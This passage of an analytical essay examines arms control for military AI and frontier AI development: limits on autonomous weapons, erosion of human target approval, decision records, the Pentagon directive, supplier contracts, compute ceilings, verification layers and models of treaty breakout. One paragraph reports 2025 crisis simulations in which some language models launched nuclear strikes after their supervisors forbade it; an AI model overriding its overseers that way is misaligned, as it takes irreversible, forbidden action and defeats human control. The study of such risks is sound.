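According to Voice of America, the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the summit Xi called for human control of AI, while Trump opposed global AI rules. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

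An earlier summit in Washington had produced more written results. China's list of them, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for a memorandum on military crisis communication. None of these limits a weapon, but the incident channel, which had no equivalent between Britain and Germany when the *Athenia* sank, could matter a good deal after an accident.

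### Four possible lines

Governments and campaigners have proposed many limits on military AI. The table compares four of them on Schelling's three reasons for preferring qualitative limits.

| Proposed line | Can the enemy recognise a breach? | Can a government hold its commanders to it? | Is a breach overt and dramatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons aimed at people | Seldom. The victim is visible, but who or what chose him is not | Fairly well, if it never issues software that targets people | Only if the attacks are numerous or someone captures the weapon |
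| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | No. The evidence is inside command posts | Very well, because few people are involved | A launch would be, but the part AI played in it would not |
| Human approval of every strike | No | It can check that someone approved, but not how carefully | No |
| Caps on number, range or duration | Sometimes, for large weapons | Well for range and duration, which software can enforce; less well for totals | No. One weapon over the cap looks like the rest |

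The International Committee of the Red Cross has drafted wording for the first line, which would outlaw autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants a similar ban, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

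For all other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross would permit only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a bus, which may carry troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. The rule is sensible for a programmer because it depends on what an object is, not on how it is being used. It is less useful to an enemy trying to check compliance. If a drone kills four soldiers standing beside a radar, the enemy cannot tell whether its target was the radar or the soldiers.

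The rule on nuclear launch decisions, by contrast, is easier for a leader to enforce than for a rival to verify. A president or party chairman can personally control the handful of people who would carry out a launch order, and coded locks on the weapons help. But a rival can see almost none of this. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers considered a fully automatic version, but the one that entered service left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. Few outsiders knew about Perimeter until Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, described it in 1993. Washington probably would not have known if the designers had removed the officers.

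It is also unclear where a launch decision begins. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a reported attack relies on warning data, estimates of the attack's size and a short list of options. AI could prepare all three while a human still gave the order. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's plan to link its forces through shared data, which AI helps interpret, also covers nuclear command and communications. The Lima statement mentions only "the decision", so it does not restrict these uses of AI.

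Caps have the weaknesses Schelling expected of quantitative limits. Russia and Ukraine make small drones by the million, and nobody could count them. Large uncrewed ships and aircraft are easier to count, and capping those might work about as well as capping battleships did. A limit on range invites disputes like the one between Washington and Moscow over the range of the 9M729 missile. A limit on duration, such as a maximum of 30 minutes to search for targets, is useful to the army that adopts it because a timer can enforce it on every crew. However, an enemy who sees the weapon for only two minutes cannot tell how long its timer lets it search.

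Negotiators could look for a limit that does not depend on software. A ban on armed uncrewed vehicles in a border zone, for instance, would cover both remotely controlled and autonomous ones, so an observer would only have to see that a vehicle had weapons and no crew. Violations of a worldwide ban would be as easy to recognise, but armies that rely on drones every day would not accept one, much as no government of the 1920s would have given up its lorries.

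### Autonomy that software can switch on

A remotely controlled drone already has a camera, a processor and the means to steer itself. To make it autonomous, an army may only have to install software that recognises targets and lets the drone attack without an order. The airframe, the warhead and the crater it leaves stay the same. An army could store the software in peacetime and send it to every unit on the eve of a war. It could therefore break out of a limit on autonomous drones in hours, whereas breaking out of a limit on missiles takes months or years.

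The Geneva experts argued over a definition for years. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target". In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had rejected proposals to define the weapons by their designers' purpose or by their main function.

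Defining autonomous weapons by their capability avoids the problem that the words "sole object" caused in the 1899 gas declaration, because a government cannot excuse such a weapon by saying it was meant for something else. But a capability that depends on software is hard to define. A definition that includes anything an update could make autonomous would cover most modern drones. If the definition covers only the software installed today, a state can comply and still make its weapons autonomous later with an update.

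Combat offers some clues about whether a drone chooses its own targets. If a drone carries on after an army jams its radio link, that is weak evidence, because operators in Ukraine often choose a target on a screen and let the drone guide itself over the last stretch. A drone that flies on through jamming may therefore still be attacking something a person picked. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable and have no radio link to jam. A swarm of several hundred drones that reacts within a second is better evidence, because no small team could control it by hand. The best evidence would be a captured drone with its memory intact, but makers can program a drone to erase its memory.

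Fujimoto and Benz contrast verifying limits on military AI with nuclear verification. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons, because trained people on both sides accept the same physical measurement. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally can't yet offer evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect method would show only what software a weapon contained when it was tested.

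Governments could use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting a limit. Fujimoto and Benz recommend them partly because countries are still working out what they want from military AI. States could, for example, give notice of tests or keep uncrewed ships away from one another. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea worked similarly, without requiring either navy to inspect the other's ships.

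### How human approval shrinks

Because autonomy is so hard to observe, many proposals focus on the person who is supposed to be in control. The Geneva draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that in September 2025 delegates were still debating what the phrase meant. "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances. This flexibility may be unavoidable, since a missile that defends a ship and a drone that hunts for tanks call for different rules, but it also means that the phrase sets no fixed limit.

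An officer has the most control when he approves each target separately. He gives up a little control for speed when he approves a group of targets, such as a column of vehicles he has seen on a screen, and a little more when he approves a type of target in an area for the next hour. The fastest option, with the least control, is to watch the system and stop it only if something looks wrong.

The chair of the expert group tried to draw a line between two of these steps. According to the United Nations transcript, a target could count as chosen by humans if the attackers had identified a particular formation themselves, but not if the system had made its own selection from a category of objects. This is a difference of kind, and probably the most useful distinction the group produced, but an enemy watching the attack would be unable to tell whether humans or the system had chosen the target.

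Turkey recorded a looser reading at the same meeting. It said the draft's references to control did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that one paragraph allowed autonomous functions within limits a human had approved beforehand, including for self-protection and navigation. It also said the text created no new legal duties. A commander who read "human control" this way could give a weapon considerable autonomy without thinking he had broken the rule.

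Even if a human must approve every target, the time spent on each one can shrink. Suppose a headquarters attacks 1,000 targets in a day and its officers work twelve-hour shifts.

| Time spent on each target | Total work | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 42 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 7 |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 2 |
| 20 seconds | 6 hours | 1 |

Human review of targets can weaken without anyone deciding to abolish it. A headquarters that is short of officers, or whose software suggests more targets each week, can approve each one a little faster. A treaty could set a minimum review time, but if a government accepted 60 seconds, its generals would soon argue that 55 was just as good. Schelling similarly asked why, if ten nuclear weapons were acceptable, eleven would not be.

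In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to list suspected militants during the war in Gaza. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male. Officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's account relies on six anonymous officers, but several of them described the same practice.

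At an error rate of 10%, a list of 1,000 names would contain about 100 mistakes. A hurried human reviewer who caught half of them would still approve about 50 names that were listed by mistake.

More time does not guarantee a better decision. In July 1988 the captain of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had less than four minutes to judge an approaching aircraft. His crew told him it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing. He fired on what turned out to be an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Some military officers think machines will eventually make fewer such mistakes than people. They may be right, but a rule that required human approval only until machines improved would be another limit that could change.

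### Records of human decisions

A government might be able to prove after an attack that a human controlled the weapon, even if the enemy could not see this at the time. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to do this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Each state would record every attack by a remotely operated weapon, including what the operator saw and did. It would also store a digest of the record in protected form, much as Garwin suggested for lists of nuclear warheads, so that inspectors could check the record if another state questioned the attack.

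Inspectors could detect frequent violations by checking a small random sample of records. Suppose a state carried out 1,000 attacks and inspectors opened 20 of the records at random. If one attack in ten had lacked human approval, the inspectors would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one such case. If the proportion were one in a hundred, their chance would be 18%. To deceive the inspectors, the state would have to forge its records before handing over the digests, when it did not yet know which records they would choose.

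The digest proves only that nobody changed the record afterwards. If a state's weapons recorded an approval that the operator never gave, the digest would still match. The scheme also misses attacks for which the state kept no record, unless somebody can show that the attack happened and that the weapon belonged to the state. Both are possible with a large drone but difficult with a small one that blew itself up.

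Armies will object more strongly to what the records reveal. A video of the operator's screen would show an enemy how well the army's sensors work, how it finds targets and how quickly it reacts. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections, and few governments would accept it during a war. An international body could hold the records until the fighting stopped, but the injured side would have to decide long before then whether to keep observing the limit.

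An officer could satisfy a rule requiring human approval for every strike by looking at the screen for 20 seconds and pressing a button. A record can show those actions, but not how much thought went into the decision.

The records would probably be most useful to the government that made them. To check whether his brigades were following his orders, a general could look at how long each approval took and how often operators rejected the software's suggestions. If one brigade had approved 400 targets in a row, he would have reason to ask its commander why. In Lavelle's command, the records of enemy fire came from the crews who were breaking the rule. A sealed automatic recording would not depend on the crews' honesty.

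### The American directive

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon has never fixed those levels. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it in one of those ways.

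The directive works mainly through reviews. Before a programme starts developing an autonomous weapon, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the officials in charge of policy and of research must approve it. Before the weapon reaches the troops, the vice chairman, the policy official and the head of acquisition must approve it. The programme has to show, among other things, that the weapon will work as intended against an enemy who adapts, and that it will stop or ask for further orders if it can't complete an attack within the limits its commander set. If machine learning changes how the weapon behaves, testers must examine it again.

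Several kinds of weapon need no senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. A drone that guides itself after an operator points it at a tank counts as semi-autonomous. A weapon's developers are the first to decide whether it is semi-autonomous. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

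Military lawyers conduct a separate review of new weapons. States that belong to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether using each one would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Turkey, which also has not joined, told the Geneva experts that each state should conduct such reviews according to its own obligations. States rarely publish the results, so the reviews do little to reassure an enemy.

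The 2023 version of the directive was still current in February 2026, when a contract between the Pentagon and OpenAI cited it by date. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote, though a law of December 2023 requires it to tell Congress within 30 days of doing so. So although American officers have to obey the directive, foreign governments cannot count on it staying in force after the officials who wrote it leave.

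### A rule for machines that share a fault

Commanders may have strong reasons to switch on autonomy without permission. If enemy jamming brings down most of a brigade's remotely controlled drones, an officer who can enable an autonomous mode may save his soldiers by using it. U-boat captains felt a similar temptation in 1939. A government can avoid the problem by keeping the software from the brigade or by locking the mode with a code, much as it locks a nuclear weapon. But the brigade would then be unable to use the mode if its headquarters lost contact and could not send the code.

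Software can also break a rule that every human meant to keep. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 language models in 2025 as decision-makers in crises. Some of the models launched nuclear strikes after their supervisors had told them not to. The models are out of date and the crises were fictional, but a government that has forbidden an attack would still want to know whether its software will follow that order.

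An error of this kind differs from a captain's mistake because every copy of the software may share it. In the earlier example, 400 units each had a 0.1% chance a year of breaking a rule, and the chance of at least one breach was 33%. Suppose 400 drones run the same program and each has the same 0.1% chance, but the fault always occurs in all of them together. The average number of breaches stays at 0.4 a year. The chance of any breach in a given year falls to 0.1%, but if one occurs, there will be 400 attacks at once.

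Real forces would be somewhere between the two, since drones of the same type meet different conditions. But an enemy who is patient about accidents will reasonably excuse one attack and not 400. The earlier calculation about reprisals, in which a third breach was strong evidence of a dishonest enemy, assumed that accidents are independent. A faulty update could cause three breaches in a minute even if the government responsible was honest. That government would have to explain itself quickly, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 might help.

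### The school at Minab

AI-assisted targeting was used on a very large scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a Palantir software system that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

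One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. American officials who spoke to reporters blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

The evidence establishes that the strike on the school happened and that American forces were using an AI-enabled system at the time, but not that AI selected the school, that it handled old data worse than an analyst would have, or that a slower review would have caught the mistake. People have also bombed the wrong building because of old maps without using AI. In 1999, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistakenly placed another building at its address.

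None of the four lines in the table fits this case well either. Maven proposes targets but does not attack them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that an officer always approves the strikes. If one approved this strike, it complied with a rule requiring human approval. The school was a fixed target on a list, so a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people would not have applied. A limit on how many targets a headquarters may approve each day might have given the officers more time, but an enemy couldn't verify such a limit, and a general under pressure would want to raise it.

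Rescuers at Minab could identify a school and fragments of a missile, but they could not tell from the rubble how the school had got onto the target list. After the attack at Ypres, by contrast, observers could at least see that the smoke was gas.

### Suppliers and their contracts

The armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, some of which have tried to limit how it is used. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. It accepted most military uses but excluded two: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons.

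In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either excluded use, but that a company should not have a say in legal military decisions. Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

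OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. Its published terms forbid using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. One such policy, Directive 3000.09, requires only "appropriate" judgement. OpenAI said the contract fixed these rules as they stood on that date, so a later change to the directive would not loosen them. It also said its models would run only in data centres, not on the weapons. This may be the stronger safeguard, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model running in a data centre.

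A company can enforce a contract only if it knows what its customer is doing. Maven reportedly ran Claude when the Iran war began, the day after Hegseth's deadline. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The military keeps its targeting secret, and a supplier whose model runs on a classified network may see little of its use. Although Anthropic could negotiate the wording of its two exclusions, it could not send inspectors to command posts to check that the military was following them.

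An AI supplier has more control over its product than over its customer. It can train a model to refuse certain tasks, which works a little like a lock on a weapon and applies to a general as well as a sergeant. But the customer can ask for a version without the refusals, buy from a competitor, or modify a model that its makers have published for anyone to download.

Companies also have little influence over rival militaries. Even if every American supplier refused to work on autonomous weapons and kept its word, Chinese and Russian commanders would still have to assume that the Pentagon might build them itself, and most of the contracts that could show otherwise are secret.

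## Limits on computing power for AI

Several proposals for limiting AI restrict the computing power used to train a model instead of what the model can do. This is because a foreign observer can photograph the building where a company trains a large model, but cannot tell whether a drone's software chooses its own targets. Most of these proposals aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, or to warn other states that someone may be close to it.

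### Counting operations

Developers train a language model by having it predict text, one word or piece of a word at a time, and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb,

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text.

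Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion pieces of text takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector who knows neither figure can estimate the total from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training. At that speed, about 320 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

Limits on compute appeal to treaty designers because much of the infrastructure is physical. Daley points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that a large training run produces evidence before the model is finished. Few companies can make the chips. Capability is much harder to limit directly, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

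A compute threshold sets a limit or a reporting duty at some number of operations. A cap on each training run is a characteristics limit, like the 35,000-ton cap on battleships, and it too requires negotiators to define what counts toward the total. They would have to decide whether to include failed runs, later rounds of training, and the computing that produces artificial training data, and whether an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers.

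No single threshold stands out. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25 FLOP, and a California law of 2025 used 10^26. Both are powers of ten, like most of the sums of money people named in Schelling's puzzle, but they do not match.

### What the proposals would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The ceiling is low, since by the paper's figures two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much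 computation.

Under the same draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, could disrupt the work by other means.

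Daley examines a weaker agreement between the same two countries. Each could carry out runs above an agreed size on the covered chips, provided it declared them in advance and accepted monitoring. He thinks such an agreement makes sense if both sides expect AI development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a lead could become permanent, the country ahead would have little reason to declare its runs in advance.

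Another plan, Plan A from the research group AI Futures Project, has the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the terms: each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and all training takes place in audited clusters.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants laws to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

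The waiting period limits time instead of compute, but like other numerical limits it is easy to change, as the drop from 60 days to 14 suggests. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because the company could keep using its previous model during each wait.

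The rule also depends on purpose. Anthropic's version applies to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" and, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, does not limit safety and security work. The same experiment can serve both aims, and an outsider cannot tell which one the researchers intended.

| Proposed rule | What it makes illegal | Type |
|---|---|---|
| No run above 10^24 FLOP | A larger run by anyone, anywhere | Quantitative (a characteristics limit) |
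| No undeclared run above a threshold | Secrecy about a large run | Qualitative, but a number decides which runs it covers |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Using a new model too soon to build the next | Quantitative |
| No more than 16 chips outside monitored sites | Any larger hidden cluster | Quantitative, but close to a ban on hidden clusters |
| No unregistered AI chips | Possessing one | Qualitative |
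| No research towards superintelligence | Certain experiments and publications | Qualitative, but hard to define |

### From a ceiling to a register

Suppose an inspector finds 320 H100s in a warehouse. If the only rule is a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per training run, she has to find out what the chips have been doing, how fast and for how long. The owner can say that the chips serve customers or simulate the weather, or that every training run stops at 9 × 10^23 FLOP. If there is also a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and the warehouse is not a monitored site, she can establish a violation by counting the chips.

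A chip register would work like the tags on missiles or the 1946 plan for uranium mines. Even one unregistered chip would be a violation, whatever its owner used it for.

The limit of 16 chips is arbitrary, but it is far below what a violator would need. At the speeds above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and reaching it in 90 days would require 20 times as many chips. The limit protects the lower threshold much less well, since 16 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days without anybody's approval.

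The register has to cover chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues expect governments to search for them through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They put the 2025 price of 320 H100s at about $10 million, so a violator could exceed the ceiling with a very small share of the world's chips.

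The numerical ceiling still applies inside a monitored site. The draft allows chips to run existing models for customers, but the same chips can also train new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually distinguish the two uses, but at first inspectors would need continuous physical access.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, examines how states could verify compliance with such rules even if a government was determined to cheat. It draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what its owner said it was, and that nobody was doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent ways of getting evidence.

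| Layer | How it would work | What exists | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected log of what it runs | Some features are already common | Designs that rivals can trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record traffic between chips | Perhaps some suitable equipment | Software to match the traffic with declared work |
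| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the work declared with the work the chips could have done | Perhaps some suitable sensors | Tests for faked work, tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Precedents; could start soon | Depends on how loyal the accomplices are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Precedents; could start soon | Accomplices may lie well |
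| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Under one technical method of verification, a company would declare a training run and save its code, data and copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on a small cluster that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched. They would then add up the declared computation and compare the total with an estimate based on the site's power consumption. A large gap would suggest that the chips had also been used for undeclared work.

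In a large data centre, a small gap in inspectors' accounting could hide a violation. If a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of their work, the remaining 1% equals the work of 1,000 chips. Those chips could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, three times the ceiling in the draft treaty. Baker and colleagues studied only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, so their cautious optimism may not apply to a ceiling that 320 chips could break.

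Several layers help only if they fail independently. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would together have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7^6). The three that rely on people would alone have a 66% chance. But a police state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably makes foreign spying harder too. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

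### What a fixed ceiling permits after three years

Scher and colleagues say training methods have historically improved by a factor of three a year, meaning that each year developers need only a third as much computing to reach the same capability. The figure comes from a 2024 estimate and may be too low now. The Straits Times reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

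Suppose a treaty fixes the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP. After *t* years, a run of that size produces what would have taken 10^24 × 3^*t* FLOP when the treaty began. The last column shows the result if training methods improved twice as fast, by a factor of nine a year.

| Years after signing | Ceiling in starting-year terms | Ceiling needed to hold capability still | Unmonitored chips allowed, on the same basis | Ceiling in starting-year terms if progress is twice as fast |
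|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 16 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | less than 1 | 7.3 × 10^26 |

At the slower rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 while staying under the ceiling after about 15 months. To keep capability from rising, the treaty's members would have to cut the ceiling to 10^22, the original monitoring threshold, after just over four years. Before then they would have to monitor single chips, and eventually home computers. Under SALT I, both sides similarly kept to the frozen number of missile launchers but put more warheads on each missile.

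The average also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step. A treaty's members would have little warning that a jump like that had put their ceiling out of date.

This is why the draft bans research, a measure Scher and colleagues say they dislike. They think interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers could expose most violations, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that monitored runs used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. But researchers can keep an idea in their heads, and they now have AI to help them. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting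 to happen across the industry. If models do more of the work, a secret project will need fewer people who might expose it.

Another option is to measure something closer to capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, published its own measurements even though they would help competitors see where it stood. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

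A limit on perplexity would drift less over time than a limit on computing power, but inspectors would need access to the model, the thing its owner most wants to protect. They could not estimate perplexity from a satellite photograph or an electricity bill. Perplexity also describes a model before later training teaches it to reason at length or use tools, so the limit would not account for those abilities.

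### Less time to respond

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows that an agreement can weaken even while both sides keep it. In his model, a leader and a follower have both paused AI development, with the follower six months behind. Each has reason to fear the other will resume in secret. If the follower resumes, the leader must find out and restart before the follower catches up.

Both sides keep installing chips during the pause, and their total compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats on the first day takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits a year before cheating, it has far more compute and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months, though the gap between the two countries' models has looked the same throughout the wait.

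Let *C* be what a country gains if both keep the pause, *R* what it gains from an open race, and *T* what it gains from cheating without being answered in time. Monitors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other side has *w* months to respond. The chance that a cheat escapes is then e^(−*mw*). Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating if

*C* ≥ (1 − e^(−*mw*))*R* + e^(−*mw*)*T*,

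which means that

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w*.

A shorter *w* therefore requires more monitoring. But each unit of *m* reduces each country's payoff by η, and neither will accept a reduction larger than its gain from the agreement, so η*m* cannot exceed *C* − *R*. Gan sets *C* at 2.5, *R* at 1, *T* at 3.2 and η at 27. The logarithm is then 0.383, and the most monitoring either country will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9.

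| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the deal after paying for it (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, no deal is possible. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date falls to month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same verified safety research, it rises to month 25.5, because cooperation then carries less risk. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

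Gan warns that these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He chose the payoffs as illustrations, and other values in the paper give very different results. With the higher risks of catastrophe in the scenario behind his model, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart it, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The model also counts monitoring only as an expense and leaves out the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

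Deterrence in the model does not require a high chance of detection, either. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to make complying a better choice than cheating. But a government that believed a rival's successful breakout would be fatal would hardly accept a 68% chance of failing to catch it in time.

Even so, the mechanism is persuasive. The time to respond shrinks because compute grows, so it would stop shrinking if the two countries also froze their stocks of chips. Scher and colleagues considered going further by having countries dismantle their chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because the world would also lose the use of existing AI.

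### How an agreement might end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when members of an agreement should raise or abolish its compute ceiling. Arms treaties offer little guidance. He examined several, including the Washington naval treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, along with agreements on the climate and the ozone layer. None specified conditions under which the treaty would have achieved its purpose and could end for all members. They dealt mainly with members that wanted to leave early.

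Finke wants the limits to end on a condition that reflects the real level of risk and that everybody can recognise when it is met, but these two aims conflict. A condition such as "when AI is safe" reflects the risk, but people would keep arguing about whether it had been met. A fixed term of ten years would be clear, but AI might be no safer by the end of it, and companies would have time to prepare for a rush and to lobby against renewal. Governments could leave the decision to a council of experts, but they might then refuse to join the agreement, because the council could weigh the dangers differently from them.

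His recommendation combines the two approaches. The ceiling would stay in force for a fixed period, and a new organisation would use that time to work out when development could safely resume. The members would then raise the ceiling in steps. A limit that is meant to change under its own treaty is a poor focal point, because each increase encourages demands for another. Written steps reduce this problem, because everyone knows in advance what the next ceiling will be and who decides.

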